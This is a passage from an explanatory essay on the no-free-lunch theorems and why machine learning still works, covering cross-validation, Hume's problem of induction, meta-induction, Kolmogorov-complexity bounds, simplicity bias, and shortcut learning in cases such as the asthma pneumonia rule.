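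Sterkenburg and Grünwald's solution is that equal weighting makes the whole hypothesis class useless. Choosing the best fit still gets within 2.6 points of the best rule in the class. Since this method averages 50 percent error, the best rule must average at least 47.4 percent, and by the same reasoning the worst averages at most 52.6 percent. The bound is correct, but even the best rule is, on average, little better than guessing. It also follows that the worst-fitting rule can beat the best-fitting one in expectation only on problems where all the million rules have errors within 5.3 points of one another, so the choice of rule hardly matters.

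The class must also be small compared with the data. For the class of all 2^N ways to label N inputs, the bound falls below 50 percentage points only once there are about 1.4 times as many examples as inputs. With fewer examples, it guarantees nothing better than a coin toss, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems. A neural network with a billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each can compute up to 2^(16 billion) rules, so bringing the bound below 50 points would take about 22 billion examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that such a class is far too large to represent the network's inductive bias, which comes largely from how the training method searches the class. Their account therefore fits deep learning less well than older methods.

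Bayesian algorithms take a different kind of model, a prior distribution supplied by the statistician. If the prior expresses what she believes, she must also believe that its predictions are the best available, so she has no reason to treat "anti-Bayesian" predictions as equally good. Someone else may reject her prior, just as they may reject an engineer's hypothesis class.

### Cross-validation and its hidden assumption

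Wolpert gives the example of anti-cross-validation, which picks the candidate algorithm with the worst results on held-out data and yet does as well as cross-validation on the uniform average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend cross-validation with the same argument they use for choosing the rule that best fits the data. In a simplified version, an engineer trains m candidates on half of her n examples and keeps the resulting rule that makes the fewest errors on the other half. The expected error of the rule she keeps exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln m / n), or about 2.1 percentage points for 100 candidates and 10,000 examples. The expected error of the rule chosen by anti-cross-validation is within the same margin of the worst candidate's.

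Wolpert doesn't recommend anti-cross-validation, and finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. He is interested in it because the usual preference for cross-validation seems to rest on an assumption nobody has written down. Researchers argue about whether to favour smooth rules or simple ones, but not about whether success on fresh data is a good sign. People who run contests with hidden test data assume that it is, and so do scientists when they trust a theory more after it has predicted the results of new experiments.

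He imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms, and supposes that Smith's have usually beaten Jones's. Nothing in the mathematics shows that Smith will keep winning. There are as many possible universes in which the two swap places as there are universes in which the pattern continues. (Wolpert declines to discuss what this implies for tenure decisions.)

Suppose Smith has won 7,000 of 10,000 contests drawn at random from a vast number of possible ones. In learning theory, this is strong evidence that Smith would win about 70% of all the contests, because a sample this large rarely differs much from the true rate, whatever that rate is. Under equal weighting, every way of assigning wins and losses is equally likely, and almost all of them split the contests nearly evenly, so the chance of a record this uneven is below 1 in 10³⁴⁷. If it happened anyway, someone who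 still accepted equal weighting would have to attribute it to chance and expect an even split in the remaining contests.

Wolpert also objects to learning theory more generally. Bounds like the ones above hold the problem fixed and average over the data it might have produced, but an engineer has one set of data and doesn't know the problem that produced it. To convert such a bound into a statement about her problem given her data, she needs a probability distribution over problems. Wolpert is right about this, and the point is part of an old disagreement between Bayesian and other statisticians. The bound for cross-validation describes how the procedure performs over repeated use, which is a reason to prefer it to anti-cross-validation, but the bound does not give the probability that a particular spam filter is any good.

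### Hume's argument and local assumptions

Hume argued that logic cannot prove that the future will resemble the past, and that arguing for it from experience would be circular. His conclusion that induction has no rational justification depends on both claims.

Philosophers disagree about how the theorems relate to this argument. In an abstract titled *Inductive Scepticism and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, Schurz writes that Wolpert's theorem can be regarded as a mathematical proof of Hume's scepticism. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that the theorems formalise a different puzzle, due to Nelson Goodman. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we can't work out what colour to expect after that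 date just by assuming that the future will resemble the past. The rules x and x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) raise the same problem, since each continues a pattern in the three examples.

Lauc's comparison fits the counting proof well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald instead compare the theorems to the logical part of Hume's argument, because the theorems show that an algorithm's failure is always logically possible. On either comparison, the theorems do not prove scepticism, since a mathematical theorem cannot show that there are no good empirical reasons to trust an algorithm.

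Some philosophers try to escape Hume's conclusion by denying that induction depends on a single principle. One of them, Elliott Sober, accused Hume of confusing the claim that every inductive inference needs some assumption with the claim that every inductive inference needs the same assumption. Someone who predicts tomorrow's oatmeal may assume that the kitchen keeps its recipe, and someone who predicts house prices may assume that similar houses sell for similar amounts. Neither has to assume that nature as a whole is uniform.

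The philosophers Samir Okasha and John Norton argue that Hume was wrong to suppose that induction follows universal rules. Norton rejects every general scheme of inductive inference. Okasha accepts Bayesian updating because its conclusions depend on a person's prior beliefs as well as on the data. This is close to the idea of an algorithm that takes a hypothesis class as input along with the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald present their account as a case of this local view of induction.

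The local view makes the problem easier to work on but doesn't remove it. Each local assumption needs its own support, which usually comes from another induction with further assumptions. The result is a chain with no obvious end rather than Hume's circle. Okasha finds the chain less troubling than a single enormous assumption that nobody can test. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this leaves the matter open, but they note that the chain soon leads to beliefs that nobody got from a learning algorithm, such as a cook's knowledge of porridge. Machine learning then shares the general problem of induction, which the no-free-lunch theorems have not made worse.

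### Whether experience can teach the right bias

The theorems still apply when we choose biases by seeing which have worked. Wolpert points out that if someone records how various algorithms perform on real problems and trains another algorithm on the record, the theorems apply to that algorithm too. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) extends the point beyond machine learning to any procedure for judging whether we have framed a problem well, because that procedure itself rests on choices of the same kind.

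Ebtekar and colleagues prove that no amount of experience with earlier problems can supply a first bias, and they apply the result to evolution. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. All possible functions are equally common. Each day there is a number x, and only the creatures whose function returns x when given x survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, every survivor gets those three numbers right. If the number on day four is 0, only one survivor in nineteen lives through it, the same proportion as on day one. Selection has removed the creatures that failed without making the survivors any better at new numbers. It could do so only if some functions had been more common than others from the start.

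Schurz has the most developed proposal for getting round this, set out in his 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved*. He argues for meta-induction, which means tracking the record of every available prediction method and relying on those that have done best. He doesn't try to show that induction will succeed. Simply copying the current leader can go badly wrong. Suppose method A is right on odd days and B on even days, and that ties go to B. The copier follows B on day one and A on day two, and is wrong both times. This pattern repeats forever, so the copier is never right, while A and B are each right half the time.

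Combining the methods avoids this. The bound is easiest to see in a version that Ebtekar and colleagues use, where each method assigns a probability to the next bit of a sequence. If we average the probabilities that 1,000 methods assign to whole sequences, the resulting mixture gives any sequence at least 1/1,000 of the probability that the best method gave it. If we measure a method's loss by log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the sequence that occurred, the mixture's total loss exceeds the best method's by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. This holds for every sequence, whatever its length, and requires no assumption about how the sequence arises.

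Wolpert accepts such results and calls them free lunches. They don't contradict his theorems, which compare algorithms one at a time, because the mixture's errors depend on the errors of the methods it combines. But he doubts that these results justify much of what scientists do. Scientists consider only a few theories at once and don't switch between them after every observation, and the guarantees are weak under those conditions.

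Schurz answers that the uniform distribution gives probability zero to the infinite sequences in which meta-induction beats inferior methods, although there are uncountably many of them. He argues that we should not rule these sequences out in advance, because they are the only ones in which any intelligent method has a chance of success. He admits that meta-induction may do slightly worse than the best method in the short run, but it does well where the world is regular and avoids heavy losses where it isn't. He also grants that for any distribution that favours a meta-inductive method, another favours its opposite equally. But if the meta-inductive method has access to the opposite method's predictions, it will learn to follow them wherever they succeed.

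Schurz's guarantee resembles the one for choosing the best-fitting rule. On every sequence, the combination of methods does nearly as well as the best method in the pool, though it may do poorly if every method in the pool is poor. This is a real advantage, but it does not help anyone choose which methods to put in the pool. Schurz's condition is that we can only be expected to compete with methods accessible to us. Ebtekar and colleagues build on this idea, since a method should not be faulted for doing worse than a predictor that already contains the answers.

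### Common misreadings

The theorems do not predict how often a given system will make mistakes. The error of ½ is an average over all conceivable problems, most of which look like strings of coin tosses, so it cannot be used to determine whether a company's spam filter misses 1 percent of spam or 30 percent. The error rate of 1/8 in the textbook theorem applies to a problem designed to make a particular algorithm fail at a particular sample size. To find out a filter's error rate on real e-mail, someone has to measure it.

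The theorems also do not explain particular errors. They would still be true if the camera in Inverness had followed the ball. An engineer who blames a failure on "no free lunch" has explained why some failures are possible, but still has to find the cause of that particular failure.

The theorems do not imply that each field needs its own learning algorithm, such as one for medical scans and another for translation. They require an algorithm to do badly on some possible problems, but those may be problems that nobody will want to solve. A single algorithm could do well on scans, translation and everything else people care about, and do badly on patternless labellings. In a 2024 paper that Ebtekar and colleagues discuss, Goldblum and colleagues argued that real datasets from different fields share enough structure for one class of models to learn them all. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute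 this, but they object that success so far cannot by itself justify expecting more. They observe that engineers working on image recognition first replaced hand-designed features with convolutional networks, which build in only a few assumptions about images, and have since largely replaced those networks with designs that build in even fewer.

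## Why learning usually works all the same

Almost all the labellings that the no-free-lunch theorems count look like strings of coin tosses, but the problems people give to learning algorithms are far more regular. Spam resembles other spam, and a house sells for about as much as the similar house next door. The main explanation of why learning works is that real problems have this regularity and successful learning algorithms favour regular rules. Making this precise requires a measure of regularity, and the most general one is Kolmogorov complexity.

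### Almost all labellings are incompressible

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs it. A string of a million 1s has a very short program. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

Few labellings can be produced by a program much shorter than the labelling itself. If each of n inputs has a yes-or-no label, a labelling is a string of n bits, and there are 2ⁿ of them. A program is also a string of bits, and fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs have at most n − k bits. Each program outputs at most one string, so the share of labellings that have a program at least k bits shorter than themselves is below 2^(1−k). For k = 20, this is fewer than one labelling in 500,000, however large n is.

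Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but the length of any program that outputs the data is an upper limit on it. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) found such limits for collections of Amazon reviews and audiobook recordings. They compressed the data with bzip2, an ordinary compression program, and added the size of the program that undoes the compression. The reviews came to 393.2 MB and the recordings to 8.36 GB. The probability that random data of the reviews' original size would compress this far is less than one in a number with over a billion digits. Some of the saving might come from a wasteful file format, so they also shuffled the data at random and compressed it again. The shuffled reviews came to 836.7 MB and the shuffled recordings to 9.69 GB, so much of the saving came from the order of the data, especially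 in the reviews.

### Compressing labels with trained networks

Those figures are for inputs, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems are about labels. Any classifier that assigns probabilities to labels can also be used to compress them. Arithmetic coding stores a label in about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the classifier gave it. A label with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.1 takes 3.3 bits. If a classifier predicts one of two labels with probability 0.9 each time and is right nine times out of ten, the labels take an average of 0.47 bits each, compared with 1 bit each in a plain list. Recovering the labels also requires a description of the classifier, but its size is fixed, so the method saves space once there are enough labels.

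Goldblum and colleagues tried this with small networks on tables of data, and with convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. To keep the descriptions short, they let training adjust only 250 to 5,000 numbers, which they then rounded. A program of about 2.5 KB could rebuild the whole network from these numbers. In the tables, they gave every category the same number of examples, so that a network could not save space just by favouring a common label. For most of the tables, the compressed labels took much less space than a plain list, even counting the network and the program. The method also compressed the labels of both photograph collections.

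The same reasoning in reverse gives a no-free-lunch theorem about compressibility. Suppose that n examples have random labels from C classes. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

average loss of p ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × [K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c].

The loss on an example is ln(1/q), where q is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Guessing uniformly among C classes has a loss of ln C. A classifier with a short description and a much lower loss than guessing could be used to compress the labels, but almost no random labelling can be compressed much. For example, take a million random yes-or-no labels and a classifier whose Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest description, is 10,000 bits. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct labels is almost certainly at most about 50.4 percent. Unlike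 Wolpert's theorem, this result also covers the training data, so a classifier cannot fit random labels unless its description is long enough to store them.

### An error bound based on description length

The bound for choosing the best-fitting rule from a hypothesis class depends on the number of rules in the class, so it is useless for a large neural network unless there are billions of examples. Goldblum and colleagues use a bound that depends on the length of the rule that training actually returns. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h satisfies

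true error of h ≤ training error of h + √((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

K(h) is the length of the shortest program for h in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. The proof of the bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which the true error of a rule fixed in advance exceeds its training error by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). The proof assigns each rule h a failure probability of δ × 2^(−K(h)), which is smaller for rules with longer descriptions. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to this probability and solving for t gives the square root in the bound. Because no complete program is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−K(h)) add up to at most 1, so the probability that at least one rule's true error exceeds its bound is at most δ.

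Suppose there are a million training examples and δ is 1 percent. If a network compresses to 8,000 bits, its true error is at most 5.3 percentage points above its training error, however many adjustable numbers it had before compression. Wilson (2025) explains in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the bound is easy to apply. One trains a network by any method, measures its training error and checks the size of the stored file. The bound holds even if the training method doesn't favor short descriptions, though it is then likely to be loose.

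Goldblum and colleagues, including Wilson, applied the bound to convolutional image networks trained on tables, for tasks such as predicting airline delays. They turned each row into a picture in which each pixel stood for one feature. Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Neither is true of the columns of a table, but the networks still predicted well, and the bound came close to their measured test error. The researchers conclude that a preference for simple rules accounts for almost all of this success.

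The bound explains why a network with a short description and a low training error also does well on new cases from the same source, but not why training found such a network. Finding one depends on the data as well as the network, and Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove mathematically that all real datasets will be like the ones they tried.

### Language models and simple sequences

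To test for a preference more directly, Goldblum and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They wrote formulas using addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the size of the smallest formula that produces it, and recorded the probability GPT-3 gave the first 30 digits of each sequence. On average, this probability fell exponentially as complexity rose. The largest version of the model, with 175 billion adjustable numbers, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

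GPT-3's bias toward simple sequences might have come from its training text, since people write down simple sequences more often than complicated ones. The researchers therefore also tested an untrained version of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random starting values. They generated a million strings of ten binary symbols, each from a freshly randomised network, and measured a string's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Strings with short blocks appeared far more often than they would in coin tosses.

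At a length of 100 symbols, untrained networks produced strings only slightly simpler than coin tosses did. The average complexity was 98.36 for coin tosses and about 98.00 for untrained networks of three sizes, but between 46.34 and 60.81 for trained ones. With 100,000 strings of each kind, chance cannot explain even the small difference between coin tosses and untrained networks. But by this measure, GPT-2 got nearly all of its preference for simple strings from training on text, so the result only weakly supports the idea that networks start out with a strong preference.

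There is other evidence that a network's design favors some rules over others. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues about wide networks, which have many units in each layer. A disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Trying settings at random until one fitted the training data would therefore tend to produce a rule that needs only a narrow network.

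### Flexible models with a soft preference for simplicity

An algorithm can favour simple rules without excluding complicated ones. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a restriction bias, which rules some functions out entirely. His main example is fitting a curve with a polynomial of high degree. If w_j is the coefficient of x^j, training minimises

misfit to the data + Σ γ^j × w_j², summed over all powers j, with γ greater than 1.

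With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 4 on x² and 32,768 on x¹⁵. If the data lie on a straight line, that line fits them with the smallest penalty. If they follow a complicated curve, the higher powers improve the fit enough to outweigh their larger penalties.

Wilson compared a second-degree polynomial, an ordinary fifteenth-degree one and a fifteenth-degree one with this kind of penalty. The polynomial with the penalty did at least as well as the others on all three target functions and with every amount of data he tried. In another demonstration, a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty gave reasonable curves for orderly data and could also fit pure noise perfectly. An algorithm's ability to fit noise therefore does not show that it will do badly on orderly data. The VC dimension measures the ability to fit arbitrary labels, so it is a poor guide to how well such algorithms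 will do.

Goldblum and colleagues tried the same idea on image classifiers. GoogLeNet is a small network that does well on small datasets. ViT-B/16 is a large one that does better on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The researchers trained both, mixed their outputs, and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The table gives the percentage of test images that each classified correctly.

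| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Mixture of both | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The paper describes the mixture as achieving the best of both worlds. That is true for two of the datasets, but on CIFAR-100 the mixture was about three points worse than GoogLeNet alone.

### A universal preference for simplicity

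If simplicity helps with so many problems, a single preference for simplicity might work for all of them. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) gave a labelling of complexity K a weight of roughly 2^(−K), instead of weighting all labellings equally. They proved that, with this weighting, some algorithm has an average error below ½ on unseen inputs, provided there are enough inputs in total and only a fixed number of them are unseen.

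Lattimore and Hutter's algorithm predicts 1 for the unseen inputs if every training label is 1. The labelling that gives 1 everywhere has a short program, so its weight stays above some fixed level however many inputs there are. The other labellings that fit the training data have a 0 at one or more unseen inputs. Their programs have to specify where the 0s are, which takes more bits as the number of inputs grows, so their weights shrink towards zero. For all other training data, the algorithm does at least as well as guessing on average. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because it guarantees only some advantage over guessing.

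They also proved a more useful result about an algorithm that returns the simplest labelling that fits the training data. Suppose the true labelling takes K bits to describe once the inputs are known, and m training examples are chosen at random, making up a small fraction of a large set of inputs. Apart from some smaller terms, the algorithm's error rate on the remaining inputs is at most about 2K/m. With K = 1,000 and m = 100,000, this is 2 percent.

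Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, applies the same preference to predicting sequences. It extends the average over 1,000 predictors to all possible programs. A program of L bits has a weight of 2^(−L), the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. On any sequence, the average's total loss exceeds any L-bit program's total loss by at most L bits.

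One objection is that simplicity depends on the language. In the puzzle about f(0), the rule x seems simpler than x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), but in a language with a built-in command for the second rule, the second might be simpler. Any set of prior probabilities can be turned into a code in which probable things have short descriptions, so every preference is a preference for simplicity in some language.

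The standard reply is that the complexity of any string differs between two languages by at most a constant, the length of a translator that lets programs in one language run in the other. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that for any particular string, one can choose two languages that make the difference as large as one likes. This qualifies Lattimore and Hutter's claim that their preference favours no particular kind of structured problem.

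Ebtekar and colleagues, who also include Hutter, put the same question to Goldblum and colleagues: low complexity relative to what? They propose measuring it relative to the information one already has, which they call an information vantage point. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but it has a short description from the vantage point of a computer with internet access, because a one-line command can fetch it. This measure also separates the two rules in the puzzle. It is easy to write a method that settles on f(x) = x after seeing only f(4) = 4, but nobody could have picked out the other rule before seeing all three examples, because it contains the numbers 4, 8 and 11.

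They then prove that Solomonoff induction from a given vantage point is close to the best possible. On any sequence, its loss exceeds a rival predictor's by at most the information about that sequence that the rival's code contains and the vantage point lacks, plus a constant. A program that contains next year's sports results would predict them much better, but nobody can write that program this year. Like Schurz's guarantee for meta-induction, this one is comparative. The predictions may still be poor, but then no predictor that people could realistically build would do much better.

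No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because calculating the average would require knowing which programs eventually produce output, and no program can determine this in every case. An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable method can offer the same guarantee either. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence in which each bit is one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most ½. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, so some other program predicts it perfectly, while the first predictor loses at least one bit at every step.

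Running programs for longer approximates Solomonoff induction ever more closely, but there is no way to know how close the current approximation is. Sterkenburg notes that anyone who wants to make a prediction has to stop at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

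Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity makes Solomonoff induction reliable in the long run. The proof of its reliability requires only that every program in the average has some weight, and one can define the same family of averages without mentioning short programs. He is right about the long run, but with limited data the weights matter a great deal, because a predictor with a very small weight may take too long to influence the average. Ebtekar and colleagues offer Solomonoff induction as an ideal to compare real systems against, and they call the evidence that neural networks approximate it preliminary.

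### Different tasks need different biases

Even if real problems are mostly simple, a neural network's particular preference for simplicity may not suit all of them. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this by changing the activation function, which each unit of a network applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The researchers instead used a second training process to shape the function, adjusting about 50 points to get the best results on data held out from ordinary training. They measured a network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight paths between training inputs.

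For sorting images into categories, the new activation functions were hardly better than ReLU. On the same images, they clearly helped when a network had to predict a number on a scale instead of a category. On 16 tables of data, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, but networks with the new functions did about as well as the trees. Accuracy was highest at low complexity for some tables and at high complexity for others. A single function learned from 22 arithmetic and similar tasks raised average accuracy on them from 19.9 to 61.5 percent. Teney and colleagues used small, plain networks, so larger systems may behave differently. They also accept that a preference for simplicity works well on average.

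One of those tasks was addition modulo 27, which has low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program can compute it. But its output drops suddenly from 26 to 0, so it counts as complex by the measure that Teney and colleagues used. This suggests that ordinary networks are biased more towards smooth functions than towards short programs. The results are compatible with the claim that most real problems have short descriptions, but some of those descriptions may be hard for a network to learn. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer does a limited amount of computation on each input, so there are many short algorithms that it can't carry out, even though they would generalise well.

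### When the simplest rule that fits is wrong

An algorithm that prefers simple rules makes errors when the true rule is not the simplest one that fits the training data. In the puzzle about f(0), an algorithm that prefers straight lines would get f(0) wrong if the true function were the cubic.

The true rule can itself be very simple. Lattimore and Hutter consider the sixteen strings of four bits from 0000 to 1111, where the label of each string is its first bit. Suppose the training data are the first eight strings, from 0000 to 0111. All eight have the label 0, so the simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", and this is wrong for every one of the remaining eight. If coin tosses select the training strings instead, they will almost certainly include some that begin with 1, and the simplest rule that fits will very likely be the true one. (With so few strings the outcome depends on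 the language, but the same thing happens with thousands of longer ones, where the language matters much less.)

More training data of the same kind would not prevent the error. With strings of ten bits, an algorithm could train on all 512 that begin with 0 and still return the rule "always 0". If an engineer held back some of those 512 strings as a test, the rule would make no mistakes on them.

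## Rules that fit the training data and fail elsewhere

Trained systems can fail on photographs, medical records and computer games in the same way that the rule "always 0" fails on strings that begin with 1. Several rules fit the training data, and the algorithm's inductive bias and chance together determine which one it returns. A held-out test will not distinguish between these rules if they agree on the kinds of cases it contains, but they give different answers on cases of another kind.

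Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so a rule could sort the pictures by shape, position or number of white pixels, and any of these rules would pass a held-out test on pictures made in the same way. The network passed too, but it had learned to sort by position, so it did no better than guessing on pictures where position no longer indicated shape.

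The network's design helps explain this. It was fully connected, meaning that each unit in its first layer had a separate adjustable number for every pixel, so it could easily express a rule about position. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which responds to a pattern the same way wherever it appears, would not have made the mistake. Nothing in the training pictures showed that people wanted the network to sort by shape.

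A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in general. This differs from overfitting, where a rule fits the training examples but does badly on new examples from the same source. Testing on held-out examples from that source detects overfitting but not shortcuts.

Networks can learn many shortcuts from ordinary photographs. Cows mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts the label "cow" well, and networks have failed to recognise cows on a beach. One network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Networks also rely heavily on texture, and may classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar case in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart colours that rats can barely see, but were in fact smelling the paint.

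### Networks that differ only in their random numbers

Random numbers usually set a neural network's starting values and the order in which it processes the training examples. A single number, the seed, determines all of these random numbers. Engineers usually pick a seed for convenience, and networks trained with different seeds normally get almost the same test score.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied whether such networks also behave alike under new conditions. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many rules that do equally well on a held-out test. Let R(f) be the expected error of a rule f on the training distribution, and let F* be the set of rules in the hypothesis class with R(f) close to the lowest possible. A good test score is evidence that the trained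 rule belongs to F*, but it does not show which member it is. If the members behave differently in use, the engineer has in effect picked one at random.

The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. They also tested 30 versions of a larger network called BiT. All 30 started from one network already trained on about 300 million pictures and differed only in the random choices made during a final round of training on ImageNet. The researchers then ran stress tests on both groups, using inputs chosen to probe particular weaknesses. Some tests used distorted copies of the ImageNet test pictures, and another, ObjectNet, used pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

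| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Underspecification explains why some of the ResNet-50 networks did so much worse than others on pixelated pictures, but not why they all did badly. The networks' scores were practically tied on ordinary pictures, but the spread was about twenty times as large on pixelated ones. Scores on the ordinary test did not clearly predict scores on the distorted pictures, so an engineer who kept the network that did best on the ordinary test, out of the 50, would have had little reason to expect it to do best on pixelated pictures.

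Networks with equal scores can also make different mistakes. On average, a pair of the ResNet-50 networks gave different answers for 51 percent of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with about 25 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a system meant to help clinics detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. A clinic's camera may differ from those that took the training photographs. The researchers trained ten copies of the system that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC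 of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The ten AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Some extra variation was expected, because the new camera supplied only 287 pictures, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a difference this large would have occurred by chance less than 1 percent of the time (p = 0.007). Two of the ten models also gave similarly reliable probabilities for each of the four familiar cameras, so a hospital choosing between them would have seen similar test results, but their reliability differed clearly on the fifth camera.

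A similar experiment on skin conditions gave weaker evidence. The accuracy of ten identically trained models varied more than expected for one skin type (p = 0.03). But the researchers checked four skin types, and at least one result this strong would occur by chance about one time in nine. They call these results exploratory.

The seed can also determine how much a model relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. In some copies, the score for pairs such as "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking" depended strongly on how many women work in the profession. In others, this link was much weaker, though all the copies did about equally well on the standard test.

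### The asthma rule

Sometimes a misleading feature also improves predictions on the held-out test. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from underspecification, because the wrong rule then scores higher on the test than the right one, rather than equally well. They cite a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues, in which a network diagnosed skin cancer partly from the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions.

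In the best-known case, a research project in the mid-1990s trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced a list of readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

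The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die was true of the training data, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A held-out test would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in it had received the same care and the rule predicted their deaths correctly. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the intensive care that kept asthma patients' death rate low.

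The researchers noticed the rule because they could read it. The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which nobody could read. On one dataset, the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features. The researchers were sure that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew ways to remove it. But they decided against using the networks on patients because they couldn't find out what else was wrong. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

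About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets. They trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 of its 14,199 patients and tested it on the rest. The model represents each feature's effect as a graph that a doctor can inspect and redraw. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because those patients also received earlier or more intensive care. According to the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team believes that the 1990s neural network had also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk. Nobody knew this at the time because the rule-based method had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The new model's readability did not reduce its accuracy on these data. Its AUC was 0.857,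 compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

Whether the asthma rule counts as an error depends on what the model is for. In the slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana describes the unrepaired model as good for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under the usual care. The model needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose a treatment.

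### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

Image classifiers usually have no list of rules to read. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from these two sources combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana.

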